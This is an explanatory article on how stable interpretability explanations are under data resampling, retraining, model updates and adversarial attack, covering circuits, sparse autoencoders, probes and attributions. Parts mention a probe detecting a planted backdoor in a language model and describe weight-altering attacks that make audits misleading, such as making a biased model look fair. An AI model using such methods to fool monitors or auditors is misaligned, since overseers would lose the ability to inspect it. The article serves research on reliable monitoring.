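# Do interpretability findings hold under adversarial attack and across model updates?

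## What it means for an explanation to survive a change

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The people who build a network choose how to train it, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies what the network learns, and the weights come without labels. Interpretability researchers study the network and propose what particular parts of it do. Here, "explanation" means a proposal of this kind, such as that a few components work out who receives the drink in a sentence about two people, or that a pattern of activity stands for the Golden Gate Bridge.

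Researchers usually find an explanation using one model and a limited set of inputs, and other people then rely on it for different inputs and later versions of the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers keep training most deployed language models, or fine-tune them for particular tasks, while most research on their mechanisms examines a single snapshot from the end of pre-training. Safety monitors that read a model's internal activity have the same problem, because developers often train them once and keep them fixed while updating the model, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes. Even when the model stays the same, an explanation can look right on the data used to find it and fail on other data, which is the problem that motivates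 *Certified Circuits* (2026).

### The residual stream and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel, moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it:

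$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a running total called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, we can split it at any depth into the token's original embedding plus whatever each earlier component added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. A model's activations are the values that appear inside it while it processes a text. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

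A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. The standard example is indirect object identification, where a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers pick a dataset that defines the task, treat the model as a graph whose edges carry information between components, and extract a sparse subgraph that performs the task. The choice of dataset therefore shapes the explanation.

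Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative and watching the output. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the activation from a corrupted input. For the store sentence, Tigges and colleagues used the corrupted version "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is John. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the corrupted one. If the model still ranks Mary above John, the circuit is sufficient for the task. The circuit is necessary if ablating it alone removes this ranking.

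Faithfulness puts a number on this. It measures how closely a circuit, or any other stand-in, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. For the store sentence the behaviour is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for "Mary" and for "John". Call that gap $M$. A common version of the measure sets the corrupted run to 0 and the full model to 1:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

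The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and it becomes erratic when the full and corrupted runs barely differ. Barez and colleagues point out this weakness in a closely related measure. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while using no more than 5% of its edges. That threshold is demanding for such a small subgraph, but up to a fifth of the performance can still depend on the rest of the network. Components outside the circuit may also handle unusual cases missing from the dataset, and an attacker could look for weaknesses there.

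### Features and the networks that expose them

Heads and MLPs are large units, and a label for a whole MLP tells a reader rather little. Single neurons turn out to be a poor alternative, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common way around this. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the vector from those entries:

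$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, uses the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ to compute a score for every dictionary entry. The function $\phi$ then sets most of the scores to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the directions for the entries whose scores are not zero. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ and, in the original design, penalises large values in $z$ so that few entries are active at once. Each entry is a feature, and its human-readable label, usually written by an automated pipeline, is based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

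A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than a state, as an SAE's features do. A related method, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary from two models together.

The labels on SAE and transcoder features describe a stand-in for the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that these features are only as trustworthy as the match between the stand-in and the model. One check is to put the stand-in's output back into the model and see how much the predictions change. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that when researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a multi-layer transcoder, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

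A second check looks at the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the error of the reconstruction with the natural spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A reconstruction error of 0 means the dictionary reproduces the activations perfectly. At 1, it does no better than always guessing the average activation. Above 1, it does worse, which can happen when someone applies an old dictionary to a model that has since changed.

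To compare the explanations of two inputs, researchers often list the most active features for each and measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two top-20 lists share 8 features. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 8 = 32 different features, so their Jaccard index is 8/32 = 0.25. Even two lists that share half their entries score only 10/30, or 0.33. Some papers, including *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), instead divide the number of shared features by the length of the list, which gives 8/20 = 0.40 for the first pair. Figures from papers that use different measures therefore need converting before they can be compared.

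The Jaccard index also doesn't account for what features mean. SAE dictionaries often contain several features for nearly the same concept. If a reworded sentence activates one of these in place of another, the index falls, even though a person reading the labels would notice no difference. The index can also stay high when only one feature is swapped, even if that feature was the one that mattered.

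### Probes and input attributions

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + b$, and treats a high value as a yes. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that later layers use it, and Barez and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from probe accuracy alone. That may not matter much if the probe is only used as a monitor. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that could tell when a planted backdoor in a language model was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

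The usual metric for such detectors is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, not on the alarm threshold, so an update that raises every score by the same amount can cause many more false alarms without changing the AUC.

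Input attributions, which are older than most of these tools, score each token or pixel by its influence on the output. They often use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The scores show which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them.

### What can change

An explanation can come under strain from four directions, and they differ in what they leave fixed.

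Researchers can rerun an analysis on a new sample of data or with a new random seed (the starting number for the random choices in, say, training an SAE). Neither changes the model or its computation on any given input, so any difference in the resulting explanation comes from the method. The amount that explanations vary in this way is the noise floor for judging the effects of other changes.

Changing the input is a less clear test, because the activations change even though the weights stay the same. The model may use different internal computations for two sentences that look equivalent to a person. The survey defines stability as robustness to changes that should not affect the result, and it includes paraphrasing among them. This assumes that the model treats paraphrases alike, which it often does not. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single content word with a synonym, GPT-2, a small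 language model from 2019, predicted a different next token in 21% of cases.

The weights can also change. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, often with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and pruning deletes some of them. A new release may involve any of these changes, or it may be a model trained from scratch. If it was trained from scratch, there is no reason to expect neuron 512 in the new model to correspond to neuron 512 in the old one.

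### Four cases

An experimenter who makes one of these changes can directly observe whether the model's behaviour changed and whether the explanation changed. None of the four possible outcomes is enough by itself to show whether the explanation is good.

| | Explanation the same | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour the same** | The explanation held, or the mechanism changed and the explanation missed it | The explanation failed, or the model reached the same output by another route |
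| **Behaviour changed** | The explanation missed the change, or the change happened outside the part it describes | The explanation may be tracking a real change |

The table doesn't include the computation between the input and the output, which nobody observes as a whole. A changed explanation is a failure only if that computation stayed the same. If the computation changed, the explanation should change too. Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a sentence can replace most of the top features, but given how often the model's prediction also flips, they attribute at least part of this turnover to the model.

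Stability is useful only if an explanation is also faithful to the model, because an unchanged explanation can still be wrong. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE with built-in offsets so large on a few harmless-looking features that those features always rank highest. Its Jaccard index would be 1 under any attack, but it would reveal nothing about the model. Some existing methods have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2018 showing that some input attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, so their explanations do not depend on what the network has learned.

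Unchanged behaviour does not guarantee an unchanged computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows this with six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva coded each algorithm into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy would hardly have distinguished the networks that sort from those that count.

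Looking at a model's activations is a better check than looking at its behaviour alone. Li and colleagues searched for small edits to a text that change its SAE features, and found that such edits often leave the language model's own activations nearly unchanged. When the features change but the activations barely do, the instability comes mostly from the SAE. Sun and Toneva offer another check, for comparing two models. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then test whether the similarity of internal representations is enough to distinguish one model's variants from the other model. If it is not, the two models probably share an algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more alike, their sorting networks averaged 0.43 against networks with other sorting algorithms and 0.01 against the counting networks. On the John-and-Mary task, models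 from two families (GPT-2 and Pythia) scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. The method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit also affects the result.

Whether a computation counts as the same after a change also depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work showing that one algorithm can run on different circuits and that one circuit can fit more than one algorithm. Tigges and colleagues saw an algorithm move between circuits during training. On the John-and-Mary task, some attention heads stopped doing a job and others took it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm's steps would therefore have remained correct even after a description naming the heads was out of date.

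## How much explanations vary when nothing was attacked or updated

Suppose a team finds a circuit in a model, fine-tunes the model, repeats the search and gets a Jaccard index of 0.45 between the two sets of edges. Fine-tuning may have rearranged much of the mechanism, or it may have changed nothing, since two searches on the original model might also have given 0.45. To tell which, the team needs the noise floor, meaning how much repeated searches on an unchanged model differ. Few papers measure it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that researchers seldom report circuits with any estimate of uncertainty.

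### Resampling the data

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as an estimate, much like an average from a survey. A search program gives every edge $e$ a score on every input $x$. It runs the model once as normal and once with that edge carrying the activation from a corrupted input $x_{\text{corr}}$, and takes the difference:

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

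Here $M_e$ is the activation the edge carries, and $Y$ measures the output, for instance as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The program averages the scores over a dataset, then selects the edges that matter most. Another dataset would give slightly different averages.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed these scores exactly for every edge and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. This variation comes from the model itself, since an edge can matter more for one sentence than for another. Exact scores are slow to compute, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients with edge attribution patching. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded the mean.

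Choosing a circuit's edges by applying a cutoff to their average importance amplifies the noise. With a cutoff of 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 on one dataset and 0.099 on another belongs to only one of the two circuits, although its importance is nearly the same on both datasets.

To measure the combined effect with the bootstrap, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. They then ran the whole search on each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, the mean Jaccard index between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. This ordering is surprising, because one would expect a new dataset to differ from the original at least as much as a resample does. The averages also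 cover different tasks, since one of the three had no reworded version, so concluding from them that rewording matters less than resampling would be risky.

The settings of the search could matter even more than the data. One task was to continue a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, one configuration found a 10-edge circuit for this task and another found a 28-edge circuit. They shared only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The low index is partly due to the difference in size, since it could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one. The two circuits were about equally good, each giving a different answer from the full model on roughly a fifth of inputs. On the John-and-Mary task, by contrast, every configuration disagreed with this model on at least 69% of inputs.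 Instability matters less there, since none of the circuits explained the behaviour well.

A split-half test takes less compute than 100 bootstrap runs. It divides the dataset in two, finds a circuit from each half and compares the two circuits. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used one in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of how language models grade text. In Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, circuits for different grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlapped at least as much as circuits from different tasks did. In some larger models, the circuits from the two halves had mostly the same components but differed more in the edges between them.

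Feldhus and colleagues then reworded the grading instructions and searched for circuits again. The new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as the two halves had overlapped each other, so noise alone could explain most of the change after rewording. Renaming the field labels in the prompt reduced the overlap noticeably, which suggests that the comparison can detect a real change. It may still miss small effects, because each half contains fewer examples than the full dataset and so gives a noisier circuit.

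### Why averaged directions are steadier than lists

Some of this instability comes from writing an explanation down as a list. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, describe a method that produces both a list and an average, so it is a convenient place to see the difference. The method is meant to reduce a behaviour such as toxic writing. It links an SAE feature in one layer to a feature in the next SAE layer if both are active on the same input and their decoder directions are similar. It keeps the links that occur more often on toxic prompts than on harmless ones, by more than a set threshold. For each layer $l$, it then averages the decoder directions $d_{l,i}$ of the features $\mathcal{F}_l$ that still have a link:

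$$v_l = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}_l|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}_l} d_{l,i}$$

Adding a multiple of $v_l$ to the residual stream steers the model.

Imagine running this method on two samples of data and getting 20 features each time, of which 14 are the same. The Jaccard index is 14/26, or 0.54. To compare the averages we can use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If each list has $n$ features, the lists share $m$, and any two different features have cosine similarity $c$, the similarity of the averages is

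$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{m + (n^2 - m)\,c}{n + (n^2 - n)\,c}$$

This gives 14/20, or 0.70, when the features are at right angles to one another ($c = 0$), and 0.97 when $c = 0.3$. Features selected for the same behaviour probably point in related directions, so replacing six of them barely changes the average.

The average is steadier partly because it contains less information. Nobody could tell from $v_l$ which six features had changed. That is fine for steering, but to learn which concepts the model was using, a reader needs the list, and 0.54 is the relevant figure. Two studies of the same update could reasonably report 0.54 for the list and 0.97 for the average without contradicting each other.

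### Different inputs for the same task

Researchers can also change the data systematically while keeping the task fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model receives a sequence of unrelated words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. They generated three separate datasets for each condition and found the circuits with ACDC, a program that removes edges one at a time whenever the removal changes the model's output by less than a threshold. Across five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

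| Model | Edge Jaccard, same band | Edge Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on a repeat dataset, relative to own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the larger models, circuits from the same band disagree nearly as much as circuits from different bands. The difference, between 0.013 and 0.032, is statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is tiny compared with the noise. The disagreement between bands is therefore little evidence that these models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. The last column shows that circuits work just as well on another dataset from the same band, even when the circuits found on the two datasets have few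 edges in common.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that only 1–2% of the edges unique to one condition turned up in all three repeats. Adding these unique edges to the edges shared by all conditions improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band, so they were hardly specialised. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The result of a test that did not depend on the circuits was consistent with this, as swapping in the residual stream from a prompt in a different band transferred the answer as reliably as swapping within a band.

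To test whether the same procedure would detect two mechanisms if they existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits from different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, at least in a small model built to have one.

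Even so, the models do not process rare and common words identically. Bayat Makou and colleagues read out the models' provisional predictions at each layer and found that the predictions reached their final answer in later layers for rare words. The extracted circuits showed nearly the same delay as the full models, so the circuit search had not created it. Their evidence is against separate circuits for rare and common words, but it does not rule out finer differences within the same components.

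### Stable explanations that are not specific

An explanation may be stable because it would have come out the same for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks that ranged from addition to science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

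Circuits made of heads and MLPs were more consistent across examples than circuits made of neurons, but much less specific to their tasks. With heads and MLPs, the task's circuit accounted for a median of 88.6% of the units selected for an individual example, compared with 3.9% for neurons. When Li and Subramani ablated the circuits, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent largely because the same MLPs appeared in all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A preliminary test with SAE features in one model gave results close to those for neurons, with good specificity and little consistency.

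For a before-and-after study, this means that high overlap is weak evidence that a mechanism survived. An update could replace the way a model does addition, and a list dominated by general-purpose MLPs might hardly change. It helps to know how much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap, because a change is detectable only if there is a gap between that overlap and the noise floor. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When they used two different attribution methods on the same task, the index was only 0.23. Anyone who switched to a newer method while updating the model would probably see a large change from the switch alone.

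### Retrained dictionaries

Feature dictionaries have a baseline level of variation that can be measured by holding the model fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. Since the order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

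By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. These percentages are fractions of one SAE's features, and correspond to Jaccard indices of about 0.27 and 0.18. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the fraction of features with a match. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

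Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A single SAE therefore lacks some interpretable features that another training run would produce.

The overlap depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs of the older design, which penalises large activations, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest scores, even when the two were equally sparse. A noise floor measured for one kind of SAE therefore may not hold for another.

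Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference at preserving the language model's predictions. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that training another SAE would produce the same features.

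More data will not necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same features if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its entries) and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that these conditions fail in practice, because the training objective has many local optima and different seeds reach different ones.

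A more reassuring interpretation is that two dictionaries may divide up much the same region of activation space along different axes. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others which found that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in subspaces that recur between runs. If so, comparing whole subspaces would show more agreement than comparing individual features.

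### Retrained models

Training the language model itself again with a new random seed produces different weights, so a difference between the two models' explanations may reflect a real difference in what they compute. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026) compares transformers of several sizes, each trained repeatedly from independent starting points. It measures, layer by layer, how similar the attention heads' representations are across runs.

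Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and they diverged more in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than their stable neighbours. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made heads considerably more similar across runs. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

These results suggest that an explanation naming particular heads in the middle layers is unlikely to carry over to a new release trained from scratch, even if the developer changes only the seed. A description of the residual stream is more likely to carry over, but two models' residual streams can contain similar information in different coordinates, in which case a probe fitted to one may fail on the other. Variation between independent training runs is the wrong baseline for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from existing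 weights.

### What a before-and-after study needs

A study of an update should repeat the analysis on the old model and on the new one, and compare the overlap between the models with the overlap within each. One simple measure is

$$\text{excess change} = \frac{J_{\text{old,old}} + J_{\text{new,new}}}{2} - J_{\text{old,new}}$$

Each $J$ is the average Jaccard index over pairs of repeated analyses. Repeats on the new model are necessary because an update might make the analysis noisier without changing the mechanism. The same calculation works for other changes. For the word-frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b it gives 0.385 − 0.366 = 0.019, and for the small models with two rules it gives 0.789 − 0.211 = 0.578. The overlaps between conditions, 0.366 and 0.211, do not look very different by themselves, but comparing them with the overlaps between repeats shows almost no change in the first case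 and a large change in the second.

The repeats have to include every source of variation in the comparison. If researchers train a new SAE after the update, they also need to train a second SAE on the old model with a different seed. If they apply one SAE to both models, the seed adds no noise to the comparison, but the result still depends on which SAE they trained. The attribution method, circuit size and number of examples should stay the same. Within-band overlaps on the same copying task ranged from 0.385 to 0.795 across models, so a study cannot use another paper's noise floor.

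Attacks on the input call for a slightly different control, and the natural one is a random, harmless edit of the same size. Without this control, a study may attribute a change in the explanation to the attack when any edit of that size would have caused it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest at least three repeats, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten each, which helps to explain why repeats are rare. Méloux and colleagues recommend 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. None of the five Pythia models would meet that threshold on the copying task, although their circuits performed almost identically across repeats. This comparison is approximate because those repeats used fresh data instead of bootstrap samples. A fixed threshold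 is useful as a warning against taking individual edges too seriously, but it doesn't help to decide whether an update changed anything. Another approach is to build guarantees against dataset edits into the circuit search.

Researchers also need to check whether the old circuit still performs the task in the new model. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one edge to it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. With this lenient test, an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect, and circuits that differ may appear to agree.

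### Whether structural differences matter when function agrees

If someone claims only that a small set of edges is enough to perform a task, finding other sets that are also enough does little to weaken the claim. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits disabled the behaviour, reducing accuracy to nearly zero. But it would be a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit and then treat a different result after an update as evidence of a new mechanism.

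However, circuits that agree in function usually agree only on average. In the four larger Pythia models, two copying circuits agreed on whether the answer was right in 78–93% of individual examples. The explanation of a particular output could therefore depend on which circuit is used. Circuits that agree on familiar inputs can also differ on unfamiliar ones. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words achieved 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words achieved 71.7% on rarer ones. Testing only on common words would not have revealed this weakness. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. The pattern did not appear in a second task.

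The differences matter most when an explanation is used as a list of the features a model has. Suppose an auditor searches an SAE for features related to deception and finds none. Paulo and Belrose's results mean that an SAE trained with another seed might have contained one, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding makes this less likely for features that strongly affect ordinary predictions, but it is less reassuring for features that matter only in rare situations, because they would contribute little to an average over ordinary text.

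## Attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction

The variation described so far came from chance differences in the data sample or seed, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the worst case. Researchers first studied attacks on explanations in image classifiers, mostly between 2017 and 2024, and many of the models they attacked are small and old by current standards. They started from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attack on an explanation changes the explanation while keeping the classifier's answer the same.

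An attacker can change the explanation and keep the prediction by altering the input, which matters to someone who relies on the explanation of a single decision. The attacker can also alter the model's weights, which matters to an auditor who receives the model from a developer who wants to hide something.

### Fragile attributions and curvature

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested input attributions on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They produced pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same predicted label, but have very different attribution maps. The attack worked against plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those on a reference image). Influence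 functions, which score training examples instead of pixels, were similarly vulnerable.

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the cause in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. Dombrowski and others gave a similar cause in the title of a 2019 paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that the Dombrowski paper showed that input changes can steer an attribution in a chosen direction as well as disrupt it.

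A function of one variable is enough to see the problem:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\,\cos(1000x)$$

The sine term never contributes more than 0.01 to the output, so a graph of $f$ looks like a straight line with slope 1. But it oscillates so quickly that it dominates the gradient. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00314$, the output changes by only 0.003, while the gradient goes from 11 to −9. A gradient-based explanation would show a strong positive influence at the first point and a strong negative one at the second.

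A step of size $\delta$ can change the gradient by at most $\delta$ times the largest second derivative. In this example, the largest second derivative is 10,000, so a step of 0.00314 can change the gradient by up to 31. The actual change is 20. If the largest second derivative were 1, the same step could change the gradient by at most 0.003.

An attacker can change an image in many directions, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Most of these directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a small step along one hardly affects the output, but it can still change the gradient's direction if the function is curved. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an ordinary adversarial attack as pushing an image across a decision boundary, and an attack on the explanation as moving the image along the boundary without crossing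 it.

Averaging the gradient makes the explanation more stable when the input is a single number $x$. Integrated gradients with a reference point of 0 gives $x$ a score of $f(x) - f(0)$, which is as stable as the output. For an image, however, the method fixes only the sum of the scores over all the pixels. The scores can move from the dog to the grass behind it without changing that sum, which is consistent with the fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues found.

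Both gradients in the example are correct. The function did not change between the two points, and its slopes there are 11 and −9. A slope describes only the effect of a vanishingly small change in an input, so it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how much that input matters. In a real classifier this diagnosis is less certain, because the activations may also differ between the two images.

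### Altering the weights

Attacks on the weights fine-tune a finished model with two aims at once, and most of them fit one general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first term grows as the model departs from its old behaviour, the second grows as the explanation moves away from what the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Nanfack and colleagues credit an early version to Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who fine-tuned a model so that its attributions changed while its accuracy stayed the same.

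How much we can learn from such an experiment depends on the keep term, the part of the fine-tuning loss that penalises changes to what the attack is meant to preserve. If it covers only the outputs, fine-tuning can change the network's internal computation, and a new explanation may correctly describe the new computation. If it also covers the internal activations, a new explanation is more likely to be false.

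### Replacing the top images

A common way to interpret a unit in an image classifier is to look at the photographs that activate it most strongly. Nanfack and colleagues attacked these explanations in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The units were channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. The attack's loss function included a term to preserve only the model's outputs.

They first replaced the top images of a single channel, which lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. This was an easy target, because deleting the channel altogether lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. They then attacked every channel in a layer together, since deleting a whole layer would ruin the classifier. In the last convolutional layer, nearly all the top images they inspected were replaced by pictures of other things, and accuracy fell by less than half a point, to 56.2%. In another version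 they chose the replacements themselves, and photographs of goldfish filled part or all of the top ten for many channels.

The top images are only the extreme end of a ranking, so Nanfack and colleagues also compared the order of a large set of images before and after the attack using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. After the attack on the last convolutional layer, τ averaged 0.53, so roughly three quarters of all pairs of images kept their order. The channels had therefore changed, but much less than their top images suggested. Early layers, which detect edges and colours, were harder to alter, and τ was 0.68 in the first one.

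Nanfack and colleagues found little sign that the old concepts had just moved to other channels, which would have left a list of concepts for the whole layer correct. They compared each original channel with all the others in the altered model, though they concede that their measures may be imperfect.

They also tried to make a biased model look fair. They reduced the difference between how 200 units that respond to people react to men and to women, which made the top images more balanced. The model's bias hardly changed. For the class "baseball player", the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised actual players fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. An auditor who judged the model by its top images would have overestimated the improvement.

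### Replacing synthetic pictures

Feature visualization generates a synthetic picture, instead of using photographs, to show what a unit in a network responds to most. A program usually starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to raise the unit's activation. The pictures it produces along the way look nothing like photographs, and the network can behave differently on them without any effect on how it handles normal inputs.

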